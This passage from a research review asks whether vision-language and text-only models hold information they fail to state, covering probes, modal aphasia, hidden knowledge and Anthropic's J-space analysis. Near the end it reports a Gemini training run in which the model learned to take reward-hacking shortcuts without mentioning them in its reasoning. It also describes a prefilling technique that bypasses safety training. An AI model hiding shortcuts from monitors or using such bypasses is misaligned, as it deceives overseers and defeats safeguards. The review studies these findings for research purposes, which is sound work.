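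Arrows are harder still. In *Signals Are Present, Predictions Fail*, Yoshida, Kudo and colleagues (2026) gave Alibaba's Qwen3-VL-8B diagrams of five shapes joined by arrows. The model named an arrow's colour correctly 81% of the time, compared with 12.5% for guessing. It got an arrow's direction right only 54% of the time, and whether a chain of arrows connected two shapes only 56% of the time. Guessing would give 50% for both. Yet probes could decode both direction and connection from the model's activations.

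"Decode" is a weak claim here, because the researchers counted any accuracy above chance as success. For each layer, they also reported the best result from any position in the picture. If 250 probes guessed independently about 200 diagrams, we would expect the best one to score about 60% by luck. For chains of arrows, probes at the words of the question did only slightly better than chance.

To test whether the model used the information the probes had found, Yoshida and colleagues replaced the activations at the most informative positions with an average. This reduced the model's accuracy on colours and shapes much more than replacing activations at random positions did. The test could not work for arrow direction or chains of arrows, because the model was already close to guessing on those tasks. For arrows, the study therefore provides evidence of a faint signal that is hard to read out,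 but no evidence that the model uses it.

Some visual information survives the handoff from the image encoder to the language model. Takishita, Gala and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Can Compensate for Deficiencies in Visual Representations*, studied older LLaVA-type models and found that the vectors for an animal's ear or tail were already close to the right word when they entered the language model. When the researchers stopped the encoder from combining each body part with the rest of the picture, the language model largely made up for the missing context.

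In *Visual Representations inside the Language Model*, Liu, Kamath and colleagues (2025) found that LLaVA-OneVision's language model slightly improved the object outlines it received, although this is one of the models that lost exact positions in the scatter plots. They also found that in a third of the questions in a test of artistic style, the language model contained the information needed for the right answer, but that information did not reach the output. This would fit a disconnection within the language model, but also information that the model never uses.

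### Blue bananas and three-legged ostriches

A model may register what is in a picture and still answer with what is typical. In *Arbitration Failure, Not Perceptual Blindness*, Nooralahzadeh, Rohanian and colleagues (2026) tested ten models on 493 pictures of things in the wrong colour, such as a blue banana. The colour in the picture won out over the usual colour in 58–96% of cases, depending on the model.

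To measure how strongly each model registered the odd colour, the researchers compared its activations for the blue banana with those for a yellow one. The activations differed about as much when the model wrongly answered "yellow" as when it correctly answered "blue". The ratio between correct and incorrect trials ranged from 0.81 to 1.20 across the ten models, and six models showed no reliable difference between the two kinds of trial. Because this comparison could pick up any difference between the two pictures, not just colour, the researchers also trained probes to identify the colour. The probes worked well from a tenth of the way through the layers, and their confidence was about the same whether the model's answer was right or wrong.

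The researchers then ran nine of the models on the blue banana and replaced the activations partway through with those from the yellow banana. This changed 60–84% of the answers from the colour in the picture to the usual colour. In most models, replacing only the image vectors had almost the same effect, and replacing only the text vectors had almost none. The colour information in the image vectors therefore affects the answer.

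Together these results support the view that the models' expectations override what they see. The models named the odd colour in most of the pictures, which they could not have done if the pathway were fully blocked. Nooralahzadeh and colleagues also report that a model's success depends on how far the correct colour is ahead in the final layer, with a correlation of 0.85 across seven models. This adds little, because the final layer's scores determine what the model writes. A more useful check would be to show the models blue objects that have no usual colour, such as mugs. If expectation is the problem, they should name the colour correctly.

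Larger models followed the picture more often in two of the three families tested. InternVL2 rose from 58% with 8 billion parameters to 87% with 26 billion, and Qwen2-VL from 75% with 7 billion to 96% with 72 billion. Results from small models may therefore overstate how often today's largest models make this mistake.

Nooralahzadeh and colleagues attribute the wrong answers to what the model has learned from language, but the expectation that a banana is yellow may also come from vision. Chen, Frank and Kementchedjhieva (2026), in *Canonical Color as a Lens into Concept Decodability in Vision Encoders*, removed the colour from pictures of 708 kinds of object and trained probes to predict each object's usual colour. On the largest version of DINOv2, an encoder that learns from images without captions, the probe was right 48% of the time, compared with 14% for always choosing the most common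 colour. The vectors for a picture of a blue banana may therefore contain some information about the usual yellow before they reach the language model.

Zhou and colleagues found a similar conflict over numbers. They paired ordinary pictures with edited ones, such as an ostrich with two legs and an ostrich with three, and asked the same question about both. Qwen2.5-VL-3B answered correctly for 138 of 197 ordinary pictures. In 131 of those 138 cases, it gave the same answer for the edited picture.

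Probes often found the true count in the middle of the network when the model had given the usual number for an edited picture. In 49.8% of these cases, a reliable probe at some middle layer gave the true count a probability of over one half, before the usual number became more probable in later layers. The figure was 62.5% for the larger Qwen2.5-VL-7B. In the remaining cases, the model may never have clearly represented the extra leg.

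Zhou and colleagues also copied the vector at the end of the question from the run with the edited picture into the run with the ordinary picture. In the 3B model, this had little effect until late in the network, and the effect more than tripled at layer 27 of 36. They concluded that the picture influences the answer only late. But Nooralahzadeh and colleagues had found that visual information stays spread across the image positions, so copying that one vector would miss most of it. The jump at layer 27 came in the attention step, where a vector collects information from other positions, so the true count may only have reached the end of the question at that layer.

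Even at the last layer, the edited picture raised the log-odds of the true count over the usual one by an average of only 0.301, which multiplies the odds by e^0.301, or about 1.35. If a model's odds were 20 to 1 in favour of two legs for the ordinary ostrich, they would still be about 15 to 1 for the three-legged one.

This small shift could be reasonable caution or a failure to give the picture enough weight. The probes cannot show which, because the researchers trained them on a collection built around altered pictures, where an extra leg is not unusual, while the model learned from data in which ostriches have two legs. When the researchers also trained the model on edited pairs, its accuracy on the cases they analysed rose from 11.6% to 65.2%, which also fits the idea that expectation overrides what the model sees.

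### Posters that ChatGPT-5 could draw but not describe

In all these experiments, the models could respond only in words. A model that generates images can also draw its response, much as Geschwind and Kaplan's patient could draw an object with his left hand. In *Modal Aphasia*, Aerni, Swanson and colleagues (2025) asked ChatGPT-5 to draw nine well-known film posters from memory and, in separate conversations, to describe them. They checked the drawings and descriptions against a list of requirements for each poster. The drawings failed about 6% of the requirements, and the descriptions failed about 45%.

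Aerni and colleagues call this gap modal aphasia and compare it with optic aphasia, although the model described the picture from memory and was not shown it. About three quarters of the errors were false details, even though the researchers had asked for accuracy over completeness and so expected omissions. For example, the model wrote that Harry holds a wand on the poster for the second Harry Potter film, but he holds a sword. Someone who knew the films but had forgotten the poster might make the same guess, so the error resembles confabulation.

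The scoring exaggerates the gap. Whenever a drawing or description contained a major invention, such as a character who is not on the poster, the researchers added a requirement that it be absent. Nearly all of these inventions came from the descriptions, so the descriptions were bound to fail the requirements added because of them. A gap remains without these requirements, because smaller errors, like the wand, were about five times as common in the descriptions as in the drawings.

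Withholding is an unlikely explanation. The model tended to refuse to draw the posters for copyright reasons, and the researchers needed a special prompt to make it draw them. If it was withholding anything, that should have affected the drawings more than the descriptions.

A bigger problem is that OpenAI has not published how ChatGPT-5 makes images. If it passes the request to a separate image model, the part that writes may never have had the details. Aerni and colleagues think the writing and image-making parts share a representation, because ChatGPT-5 can edit an image accurately over several messages. They could not check this on other commercial models, since Gemini 2.5 Flash Image, Grok 3 and Grok 4 failed to draw the posters accurately.

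### Faces and made-up words

To get around this uncertainty, Aerni and colleagues trained two open models, Janus-Pro 7B and Harmon 1.5B, to draw 600 invented people from their names. Each face had a particular eye colour, hair colour, hairstyle and accessory. The researchers changed only the language model at the core of each system, not the parts that encode and decode images, so anything the models learned about the faces was stored in the same network that writes their answers.

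The models drew the faces fairly accurately. When they answered multiple-choice questions about the same features, they were about a third as accurate as in their drawings, barely above the 20% expected from guessing. Seeing a list of options did not help them, just as it usually did not help Geschwind and Kaplan's patient.

In another experiment, the researchers invented words for shapes, positions, colours and patterns, and trained the models to draw combinations of them. The models could then draw new combinations correctly, so they had not merely memorised whole pictures. Janus-Pro put the shape in the right place in about 97% of its drawings, but when asked what the invented word for a position meant, it scored below the 25% expected from guessing. It did slightly better with shapes, naming about 23% correctly when guessing would give 14%.

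By the standards set out earlier, this is the closest match to disconnection anomia in any of these studies, because the models have the information and use it to draw but cannot report it. Aerni and colleagues found that, as a result, a safeguard that works only on words can leave a model able to draw what it was supposed to refuse.

### Why learning to draw does not teach a model to describe

The models were trained to produce a portrait from a name, but never a description from a name. Aerni and colleagues suspect that ordinary training data has a similar imbalance, because a web page with a film's title is more likely to show the poster than to describe it in detail.

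They compare this with the reversal curse, which Berglund and colleagues described in 2024. A language model that learns "A is B" often fails to learn "B is A". For example, a model trained on the sentence "The capital of Varland is Ostrel" might complete it correctly but fail when asked which country's capital is Ostrel. People who learn such a fact can usually use it in both directions.

The reverse of drawing a face from a name is looking at the portrait and giving the name. Describing the face is not really the reverse, since it also starts from the name. In both failures, training rewarded one kind of output and did not require the model to produce the other.

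If this explanation is right, modal aphasia could produce much the same behaviour as the patients' disorder, but its cause is different. The patients had lost a pathway, whereas these models never had a working route from the drawn face to the written answer. Nobody had damaged them, unlike the models in *Lesioned Multimodal Language Models Reproduce Aphasic Picture-Naming Patterns* (2026).

Larger training runs also show little transfer from drawing to language, so the asymmetry isn't limited to models that learned a few hundred faces at the end of their training. For *Towards Physics of Multimodal Pretraining* (2026), researchers at Meta trained models from scratch on different mixtures of text, pictures to interpret and pictures to generate. More text improved both the interpretation and the generation of pictures, and practice at interpreting pictures improved generation. Practice at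 generating pictures neither helped nor hurt language or interpretation.

### Newer models, and drawing before answering

Li, Hong and colleagues (2026) tested the same gap in three other models in *Can Visual Generation Expand What Unified Multimodal Models Know?* They invented 350 facts, such as the number on a player's shirt or the shape of a badge, and presented these facts only in pictures that the models learned to generate. They also gave the models 10,000 unrelated questions and answers, so that an unfamiliar question format would not explain a failure.

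Next, they added training examples for half of the invented things, in which the model drew the thing, examined its drawing and answered a question about it. They tested the models on the other half, either using text alone or letting them draw first.

| Model | Facts drawn correctly | Facts stated correctly | Stated after the extra training | Stated after the extra training, drawing first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
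| BAGEL | 31% | 9% | 17% | 21% |
| GLM-Omni | 54% | 15% | 27% | 41% |
| SenseNova-U1 | 61% | 20% | 29% | 35% |

The first two columns of results cover all 350 facts, and the last two cover the 175 that the extra training left out. Guessing would score about 16% on stated facts, so before the extra training only SenseNova-U1 did better than chance on average.

Shirt numbers give the clearest comparison, because they had to be exactly right in both the drawing and the answer. SenseNova-U1 drew 88% of them correctly and stated none. It drew 78% of book titles correctly and also stated none, but this comparison is less clear because a drawn title could contain up to three wrong letters, depending on its length, while a written one had to match apart from capitals and punctuation.

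The gap did not appear everywhere. When asked which of two countries on a map was larger, GLM-Omni answered correctly 40% of the time in words and 24% of the time in drawings. This does not mean that the model knew more in words, because a drawing also had to show both countries' names, and a guess in words would be correct half the time.

Drawing first helped all three models on average. With shirt numbers, GLM-Omni improved from 0% to 36% and SenseNova-U1 from 0% to 20%. This supports the prediction, which this report derives from Geschwind's patients, that an indirect route should help with naming. Aerni and colleagues had separately suggested that models might overcome modal aphasia by visualising things as they reason. The support is limited because the extra training had taught these models to draw and then answer. All three models still failed to state book titles after drawing first.

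The extra training helped even when the models could not draw during the test. After this training, GLM-Omni stated 64% of badge shapes correctly, compared with 12% after practice with written questions and answers alone. Each figure comes from only 25 badges, but the difference is large. It suggests that a model can learn a general way to put into words what it has learned to draw, so a lack of practice seems a better explanation for the failures than a permanent barrier between images and language.

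Li and colleagues also found that a model was usually more likely to state a fact if it could draw it. After the extra training, SenseNova-U1 stated 44% of the facts it drew correctly and 8% of those it drew wrongly. This does not show that its answers and drawings came from the same information. Some kinds of fact, such as which country is larger, were easy for this model both to draw and to state, and that alone would produce such a link.

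These 2026 results extend modal aphasia to three more models, but nobody seems to have repeated the poster test on a newer commercial model. The gap between words and images may be smaller in such a model. *Quantifying the Gap between Understanding and Generation within Unified Multimodal Models* (2026) found many questions that models could answer correctly only in words or only in images. This gap grew with overall ability among weaker models, but shrank with it among relatively capable ones.

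## Do text-only models hold answers they do not state?

A text-only model can't draw an answer it fails to write, so researchers look for hidden answers in its activations. In *LLMs Know More Than They Show* (2024), Orgad, Toker and colleagues trained probes on a model's activations at the words of its answer, and found that models sometimes encode the right answer while writing a wrong one.

A probe that scores one answer at a time may only be detecting uncertainty. A model's activations could indicate that "Lyon" is a doubtful answer for the capital of France without encoding that the capital is Paris.

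### Ranking right answers above wrong ones

To get around this problem, Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, compared many candidate answers to the same question. They paired each correct answer a with each plausible incorrect answer b. A scoring method S gives every answer a number, and the knowledge score K is the share of pairs in which the correct answer gets the higher number:

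K = (number of pairs with S(a) > S(b)) ÷ (number of pairs).

By this definition, a model has perfect knowledge of an answer if K = 1. K can be calculated with any scoring method, so it can be used to compare activations with outputs. Gekhman and colleagues used three output scores: the probability that the model writes the answer, the same probability adjusted for length, and the probability that the model replies "True" when asked whether the answer is correct. Their activation score came from a linear probe. They say a model has hidden knowledge if an activation score gives a clearly higher average K than any output score.

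One of their questions was which company produced the Volvo B58. This is a bus, but BMW makes an engine that is also called the B58. Google's Gemma 2 9B gave these scores:

| Candidate answer | Correct? | Probability of writing it | Probability of calling it true | Probe's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Volvo Buses | Yes | About 0 | 0.980 | 0.465 |
| Volvo | Yes | 0.012 | 0.926 | 0.080 |
| BMW Group | No | 0.001 | 0.980 | 0.065 |
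| BMW engines | No | About 0 | 0.245 | 0.028 |
| BMW | No | 0.761 | 0.941 | 0.024 |
| Stellantis | No | About 0 | About 0 | 0.002 |
| Pairs ranked correctly | | 3 of 8 | 5 of 8 | 8 of 8 |

K depends only on the order of the scores. The probe gave even "Volvo Buses" less than 0.5, so a yes-or-no cutoff at 0.5 would have rejected every answer. A probe that simply gave higher scores to answers sharing a word with the question would also have ranked all eight pairs correctly, so this example is weak evidence by itself.

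The full study used about 1,700 questions about people's spouses, the makers of products, musicians' record labels and the authors of books. The probe had a higher K than every output score for all four kinds of fact in all three models. On average, its K was 40% higher than that of the best output score (for example, 0.7 rather than 0.5). The gap was 57% for Gemma 2 9B but 14% for Meta's Llama 3 8B, with Mistral 7B in between.

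Asking the model whether an answer was true always gave the best output score. Models can therefore often recognise a correct answer they are unlikely to write, and asking a different question reveals some of the information that seems hidden.

### Answers missing from a thousand attempts

Gekhman and colleagues also sampled 1,000 answers to each question. For 56% of the questions, all 1,000 were wrong. When the researchers added the right answer to the list, the probe often ranked it above every wrong one. For 7.2% of all questions, the probe ranked the answers perfectly even though the sample contained no correct answer and the model gave the right answer a probability below 1%.

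That is about 13% of the questions on which sampling had failed. Luck is an unlikely explanation if the model had produced many different wrong answers. With 50 of them, a random ranking would put the right answer first only 2% of the time. A preference for likely answers can't explain the result either. The probe may have learned such a preference, because the researchers trained it mostly on questions that the model answered correctly at the first attempt, but that preference would have counted against answers the model almost never gave.

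Another language model judged which answers were correct, and a single mistake in its judgements can change whether a ranking counts as perfect. The comparison also favours the probe, because it was trained on examples of the same four kinds of fact and the output scores were not. No one appears to have published a rerun of the 1,000-answer experiment on larger or newer models.

### Information lost at the last step

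The strongest challenge to claims of hidden knowledge comes from Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026), in *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* They gave 1,200 logic problems to Alibaba's Qwen3-0.6B and asked whether each conclusion followed from its premises. Half of the conclusions were valid and the other half had one change that made them invalid, but the model answered "YES" every time.

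A probe could still distinguish valid from invalid conclusions. Villuri and colleagues reported an AUC of 0.964, where AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen valid conclusion gets a higher score than a randomly chosen invalid one, and guessing gives 0.5. The model's own output scores also contained most of this information. The score for "YES" was always higher than the score for "NO", so the model always answered "YES", but the margin was usually larger for valid conclusions. Ranking conclusions by this margin gave an AUC of 0.887.

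| Measurement | Qwen3-0.6B | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written answers correct | 50.0% | 93.2% | 84.8% |
| AUC of the output margin | 0.887 | 0.979 | 0.980 |
| AUC of the probe | 0.964 | 0.989 | 0.989 |
| Correct after moving the threshold | 81.0% | 92.7% | 94.2% |

Moving the threshold for saying "YES" raised the smallest model's accuracy to 81%, without access to its activations. Showing it four worked examples had nearly the same effect. The 8B model had a different problem, since 113 of its 1,200 answers contained neither "YES" nor "NO".

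A badly placed threshold can't explain the gap that Gekhman and colleagues found, because K depends only on the order of the candidates' scores, and adding the same amount to every score doesn't change that order. But the logic problems show how misleading it can be to compare a probe with a model's written answers. Researchers should compare the probe with the model's output scores, as Gekhman and colleagues did.

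A probe can sometimes find appreciably more information than the output scores contain. Villuri and colleagues also gave Qwen3-0.6B a list of moves on a grid and asked whether the moves led to a particular point. For lists of two or three moves, the probe's AUC was 0.704 and the margin's was 0.587. For longer lists, both were close to chance, as expected if the model could not do the task.

### What a successful probe may have learned

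A flexible probe can learn a task itself by combining information in the activations that the model has never combined. In 2019 John Hewitt and Percy Liang proposed checking for this by training the same kind of probe on arbitrary labels, such as a random label for each word. If the probe does about as well on the arbitrary labels as on the real task, its success on the real task is weak evidence that the model has worked out the answer.

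In the shuffled-label experiment described earlier, Singh and colleagues used a similar idea to test the model instead of the probe. Llama 3.1 8B and 70B predicted the probe's classification of new sentences little better than always choosing the more common label would have.

A probe may also pick up a feature that merely tends to accompany the right answer. Villuri and colleagues tested this by removing the premises, which made it impossible to tell whether the conclusion followed. The probe still scored 0.817, compared with 0.962 with the premises. On items with negation, it scored 0.933 without premises, because negated sentences often sound less plausible and the probe could use that alone. When the invalid conclusions used the same words in swapped roles, the probe scored 0.592 without premises and 0.915 with them. On those items, it must have relied on something the model had computed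 from the premises.

Testing a probe on a new kind of material can expose a shortcut. Villuri and colleagues trained their probe on 29 types of logical argument and tested it on a thirtieth, repeating this for each type. It scored at least 0.90 each time. But this test can miss shortcuts that work on every type of argument. When the 4B model had to write its own conclusions, ten simple features of the visible text, such as its length and whether it looked complete, predicted correctness better than the activations did. The models often failed by writing fragments, which are easy to spot in any type of argument. Short factual answers offer fewer such clues.

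For factual questions, a more likely problem is that a probe trained to detect truth detects something else. *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (2025) argues that internal states mainly reflect whether a model is recalling knowledge, rather than whether its answer is true. If so, the probe might classify a well-learned false belief as true.

Activations may also reveal only that a question is easy. To test this, *Masked by Consensus* (2026) compared probes on a model's own activations with probes on another model's. On a random sample of questions, the model's own activations gave no advantage, because models tend to be right and wrong about the same things. On questions where the models disagreed, the first model's own activations were about 5% better at predicting whether its factual answers were correct, but gave no advantage in mathematics. This modestly supports the idea that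 a model's activations contain something particular to its own knowledge of facts.

These checks cannot show whether the model uses what the probe finds; testing that requires intervening on the activations. Gekhman and colleagues cite earlier studies that steered models towards correct answers they had previously missed, but did not intervene on the answers their own probe found. Villuri and colleagues' probes were also purely correlational. Both studies found information that was present and unreported, but did not test whether the models used it.

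A better test would be to ask the model a question that depends on the hidden fact but doesn't require stating it. For example, one could ask Gemma whether the maker of the Volvo B58 also makes motorcycles, which is true of BMW but not of Volvo. If Gemma said no but still named BMW as the maker, and if changing the relevant activations changed its answer about motorcycles, the case would look much more like a disconnection.

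### Supplying the first piece of the answer

Researchers can also look for unstated answers without a probe. In *On the Tip of the Tongue*, Sok, Yeom and colleagues (2026) gave 16 open models the first token of the right answer and let them continue. The models came from the Gemma 3, Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 families and had from 270 million to 72 billion parameters. On English questions whose answers had at least two tokens, giving the first token corrected between a fifth and a half of each model's errors. A random token made the models less accurate.

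Larger models made fewer errors, but the share of errors that the cue corrected did not shrink. It was between 40% and 50% for every model except the three weakest. Sok and colleagues also cite Calderon and colleagues, who found that even the most advanced models are limited more by recall than by what they have stored.

People who have a word on the tip of their tongue often find it when they hear its first sound. The cue in this experiment is similar, and the errors it corrects resemble a general word-finding failure more than a disconnection. The researchers did not show that these models could act on an answer they failed to give, or that the failure was limited to one kind of input.

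The cue also reveals part of the answer. Someone who is told that the host of the 1900 Olympics begins with "P" may guess Paris without having known it. Sok and colleagues therefore compared the right first token with a wrong one that fit the same type of answer and to which the model gave about the same probability, such as "L" for London. They tested four models on questions where the right first token was not among the model's top candidates. The models continued more confidently from the right token in 60–67% of cases, compared with 50% expected by chance.

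This is evidence that the models recognised some of the right answers, but it is far from showing that they held every answer the cue produced. They also could not easily have found those answers on their own. When Llama 3.1 8B tried 36 possible first characters, it usually assigned higher confidence to its own wrong answer than to the right one.

Written reasoning is sometimes another way to reach the answer. In 16 attempts per question with reasoning, Llama 3.1 8B was right at least once on 77% of the questions that the cue had corrected, but also on 59% of all the questions it had first got wrong, so many of its errors were recoverable with enough attempts.

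### Can a model not answer, or has it learned not to?

A model has no obvious reason to hide who makes a bus, so inability is the natural explanation for most of these errors. But training can give a model a reason to leave something out. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a Google training run that accidentally applied a penalty for shortcuts to the model's written reasoning. A shortcut, which researchers call reward hacking, means earning a high score without doing the task as intended. The share of shortcuts the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% at the start of the run to 36.4% by the end.

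Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes more details from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). The run was small and did not contribute to any production model. Shortcut-related words became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning, but signs of shortcuts in its solutions became 26% more frequent. In a comparable run after Google had removed visibility of the model's thoughts, the model kept mentioning shortcuts about as often. This comparison is good evidence that pressure on the written reasoning caused the model to mention shortcuts less.

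A rough calculation shows how misleading the reasoning had become. Suppose the model took 100 shortcuts at the start and, after the 26% rise, 126 at the end. The number it didn't mention would have risen from about 11 to 46, while the number it mentioned would have fallen from 89 to 80. Someone who counted only the words associated with shortcuts would have thought the problem was getting better.

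This model could mention its shortcuts, since at first it did so nearly nine times out of ten. The figures do not show whether it could still describe the later ones if asked. It might have learned to stop mentioning them, or to take shortcuts in a way that no longer involved putting them into words. The hint experiments described earlier leave the same uncertainty.

A good first step is to compare versions of a model from before and after a stage of training. If the earlier version readily gives an answer and the later one does not, that training is probably the reason. Researchers could then ask the later version directly, with instructions that make disclosure acceptable. An answer would show that it had kept the ability, but a failure to answer would be inconclusive.

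Another way to test whether a model is withholding an answer or failing to recall it is to write the start of its reply. Sok and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Qi and colleagues, who found that supplying the first few tokens of a compliant reply can be enough to bypass a model's safety training. When Llama 3.1 made factual errors, however, a general opening to an answer made no difference, while the first token of the right answer often helped. So if an opening such as "Certainly, the answer is" brings out the missing information, the model was probably withholding it. If only part of the answer itself helps, a failure of recall is more likely. The test might not detect withholding in a model that had learned to give false answers rather than refuse, because the model could follow the opening with another false answer.

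Failures of recall should also follow a different pattern from withholding. Sok and colleagues' cue corrected about two-thirds of errors when the right first token had been the model's second to fifth choice, but fewer than a third when that token ranked below the top thousand. Failures of recall should therefore be most common where the model is uncertain, whatever the subject. Withholding should depend on the subject or on who is asking, even among equally difficult questions.

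A model that chooses the wrong option far more often than chance must have some information about the right one, but it need not be deliberately concealing the answer. When Villuri and colleagues replaced "YES" and "NO" with the letters "B" and "A", Qwen3-4B's output margin ranked the conclusions almost perfectly backwards with one order of the options (AUC 0.03). The researchers attributed this to a failure to connect the letters with their meanings. Nobody suspected the split-brain patient N.G. of hiding the answer when she made a similar error, consistently swapping the names of two letters.

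## Which of a model's internal representations can it report?

A probe can find information in a model's activations whether or not the model can state it. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (July 2026), Wes Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic instead looked for activation patterns that make a model likely to say particular words, then tested what else the model uses those patterns for. They ran most of their experiments on Claude Sonnet 4.5.

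### The Jacobian lens

The Jacobian lens estimates how the model's words would change if a pattern in its activations became slightly stronger. The vector h_ℓ,t is the residual stream at layer ℓ for the token at position t. A small change to this vector passes through the remaining layers and alters the final-layer vectors at position t and every later position t′. The Jacobian is a table of these effects. Each entry gives the change in one number of a final-layer vector per unit of change in one number of h_ℓ,t.

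Gurnee and colleagues averaged these tables over positions and over a thousand samples of ordinary text:

J_ℓ = E[∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t], for t′ ≥ t.

E stands for the average. To read a layer, they multiply its activations by J_ℓ and then apply the model's own last step, in which the matrix W_U produces the token scores:

lens(h_ℓ) = softmax(W_U · norm(J_ℓ h_ℓ)).

Here norm rescales the vector, and softmax converts the scores into positive numbers that add up to 1. The result is a ranked list of the words that these activations would, on average, make the model more likely to say next or later in the text.

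The averaging separates what a pattern stands for from how the model uses it in a particular text. Suppose that strengthening a "spider" pattern raises the score of the word "spider" by 1 in each of three texts. It also raises the score of "eight" by 2 in the text with a question about how many legs the animal has, but has no effect on that score in the other two. From that text alone, we would label the pattern "eight". Averaged over all three, "spider" gets 1 and "eight" gets 0.67, so we would label it "spider".

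### How the J-space is defined

Every token in the vocabulary has its own J-lens vector, the direction in the activations that favours that token. There are more tokens than there are numbers in the residual stream, so one could build almost any activation by combining enough J-lens vectors. To avoid this, Gurnee and colleagues allow only a few at a time. The J-space consists of all the points of the form

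a₁v₁ + a₂v₂ + … + a_k v_k, with every a ≥ 0,

where the v's are J-lens vectors and k is usually no more than 25. They found that about 25 vectors are typically active above chance level at once, although they call the exact limit somewhat arbitrary. The J-space part of an activation is the nearest point of this form, and whatever is left over lies outside the J-space.

The J-space is encoded in the same numbers as everything else the model represents, not in a separate region of the network. It accounts for less than 10% of the variance in those numbers (how much they differ from case to case). Its contents are meaningful only in the middle layers, from about 38% to 92% of the way through the model. Earlier readouts are mostly noise, and later ones mostly show the next word.

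### Does the J-space have a special role in reports?

The researchers defined the J-space by its effect on words, so changing it changes what the model says, as expected. It is harder to tell whether the rest of a concept's representation could have the same effect.

To find out, researchers asked Sonnet 4.5 to think of an item from a category, such as sports, and then name it in one word. They also recorded the model's activations for many concepts, using the prompt "Tell me about" followed by the concept, and subtracted the average for 100 other concepts. They split each result into its J-space part and the remainder. The J-space part accounted for a median of only 6–7% of the concept's variance.

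They then used one part or the other to swap the model's choice for another item, such as soccer for rugby. They counted a swap as successful if the new item became one of the model's five most likely answers.

| What the researchers swapped | Successful swaps |
|---|---|
| The J-lens vectors for the two words | 88% |
| The J-space part of the two concepts | 59% |
| The remainder | 5% |
| The remainder, with the J-space held fixed | 0% |

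In the last test, they stopped the remainder from bringing the new concept back into the J-space at a later layer. The remainder's small effect disappeared, so it must have passed through the J-space. They got a similar result when they inserted concepts into the model and asked what it noticed.

The researchers scaled all the changes to the same size, so the 59% and 5% figures don't measure how much each part contributes at its natural strength. The J-space part has 6–7% of the variance, so it is normally only about a quarter as long as the whole vector (√0.065 ≈ 0.25), and the remainder is nearly four times as long as the J-space part. The test with the J-space held fixed is better evidence, because the remainder had no effect there.

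A second experiment is less circular, because the concept that the researchers changed does not appear in the model's output. To complete "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the model has to work out that the animal is a spider. The word "spider" is in neither the prompt nor the answer, but it appeared in the readout from the middle layers. When the researchers replaced the spider concept with "ant", the answer changed from 8 to 6.

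They repeated this with 90 questions that needed a similar hidden step. Swapping the J-space part of the hidden concept changed the answer as expected 61% of the time. Swapping the rest of the concept did so 28% of the time, or 6% when the relevant J-space contents were held fixed. Swapping a hidden concept also took effect earlier in the network than swapping an answer did, which is evidence against the idea that the "spider" vector worked only because it already contained some of the answer "8". The model therefore seems to use many of the same patterns for reasoning and for reporting.

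### Naming a language and writing in it

Gurnee and colleagues next looked for tasks that use a piece of information without using its J-space form. They gave Sonnet 4.5 eight passages whose language was obvious but never stated, and asked it to do several things that depended on the language. Then they swapped the J-lens vector for that language with another one throughout the question. For a Spanish passage, with "Spanish" swapped for "French", the results were:

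| Task | Normal response | Response after the swap |
|---|---|---|
| Name the passage's language | Spanish | French |
| Name a famous author who wrote in it | Gabriel García Márquez | Victor Hugo |
| Give its word for "hello" | Hola | Bonjour |
| Name the currency before the euro | Peseta | Franc |
| Continue the passage | Fluent Spanish | Fluent Spanish |
| Say whether the passage changes language, after the researchers added a French sentence | Yes | Yes |

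Across the eight passages, the swap changed the named language and the answers inferred from it on essentially every trial. It had little effect on the model's ability to continue a passage or notice a foreign sentence. Yet the language's name appeared in the J-lens readouts about equally often in all these tasks. Finding a concept in the J-space, like finding one with a probe, therefore doesn't show that the model is using it for the task.

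The researchers changed only the activations for the question, so every word of the passage was still evidence that it was Spanish. The model may have continued in Spanish by using those words directly. But it answered "French" when asked to name the language, even though the same words were equally available then.

### Counting characters without a number

The researchers showed Sonnet 4.5 eleven passages broken into short lines. To continue a passage in the same layout, the model had to start a new line after about the right number of characters. The J-space held nothing about line length until someone asked about it, whereas in the language experiment it held the relevant word even when the model didn't need it.

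The model did this well, but the readouts showed no numbers anywhere in the prompt. When the researchers asked how long the lines of one passage were, the model answered 46, and numbers appeared at 20 positions. When they asked only for the first letter of the number, it answered "F", and numbers appeared at even more positions, although the answer contained no number.

They also swapped every number in the forties for the matching number in the sixties. The model then gave the length as 65 and the first letter as "S", but it kept breaking lines in the same places. The same thing happened with the other passages.

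The swap adds little to the evidence on line breaks because it exchanges the strengths of two J-lens vectors, and if neither is active, there is almost nothing to exchange. The important finding is that the lens did not show the numbers, but it could have missed them. In another experiment, on arithmetic-like relations between small numbers, swapping number words at normal strength never produced the expected answer in 48 attempts. Gurnee and colleagues suggest that the model may represent small numbers in a form that does not match the J-lens vectors for number words.

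The same separation between using a property and labelling it appears in grammar. When a sentence called for an adjective next, the model produced "unacceptable", and "adjective" was not among the top words in the readout. When the model was asked which part of speech came next, "adjective" appeared in the readout at three positions.

The label can also change while the property stays the same. The researchers told the model to imagine that some JavaScript code was written in Python, and ran similar tests with verb tense, parts of speech and capital letters. These instructions typically raised the imagined label in the J-space by several standard deviations. The researchers also built a probe for each real property from activations outside the J-space. The instructions moved these probes by no more than about one standard deviation, while text that really had the property moved them by three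 to six. A report that draws on the J-space could therefore describe what the model has been told to imagine instead of how it represents the text.

### What the model loses without the J-space

To see what the J-space is needed for, the researchers deleted its main contents while the model was running. At each position, they removed the ten most active J-lens vectors across a range of middle layers. They left in the vectors for the words the model was most likely to say next, so that they would not just be blocking its answer.

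Even the heaviest deletion barely lowered Sonnet 4.5's scores on multiple-choice knowledge questions. The model could still find answers in a passage, classify the sentiment of a text, judge whether sentences were acceptable English and pick the odd one out. But its accuracy on questions with a hidden step fell almost to zero. It also did much worse than an intact Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model, at translation, summaries, analogies, sonnets, a simple cipher and open trivia questions. Its scores on mathematical word problems fell much less if it could write out its working, probably because the text then held the intermediate results.

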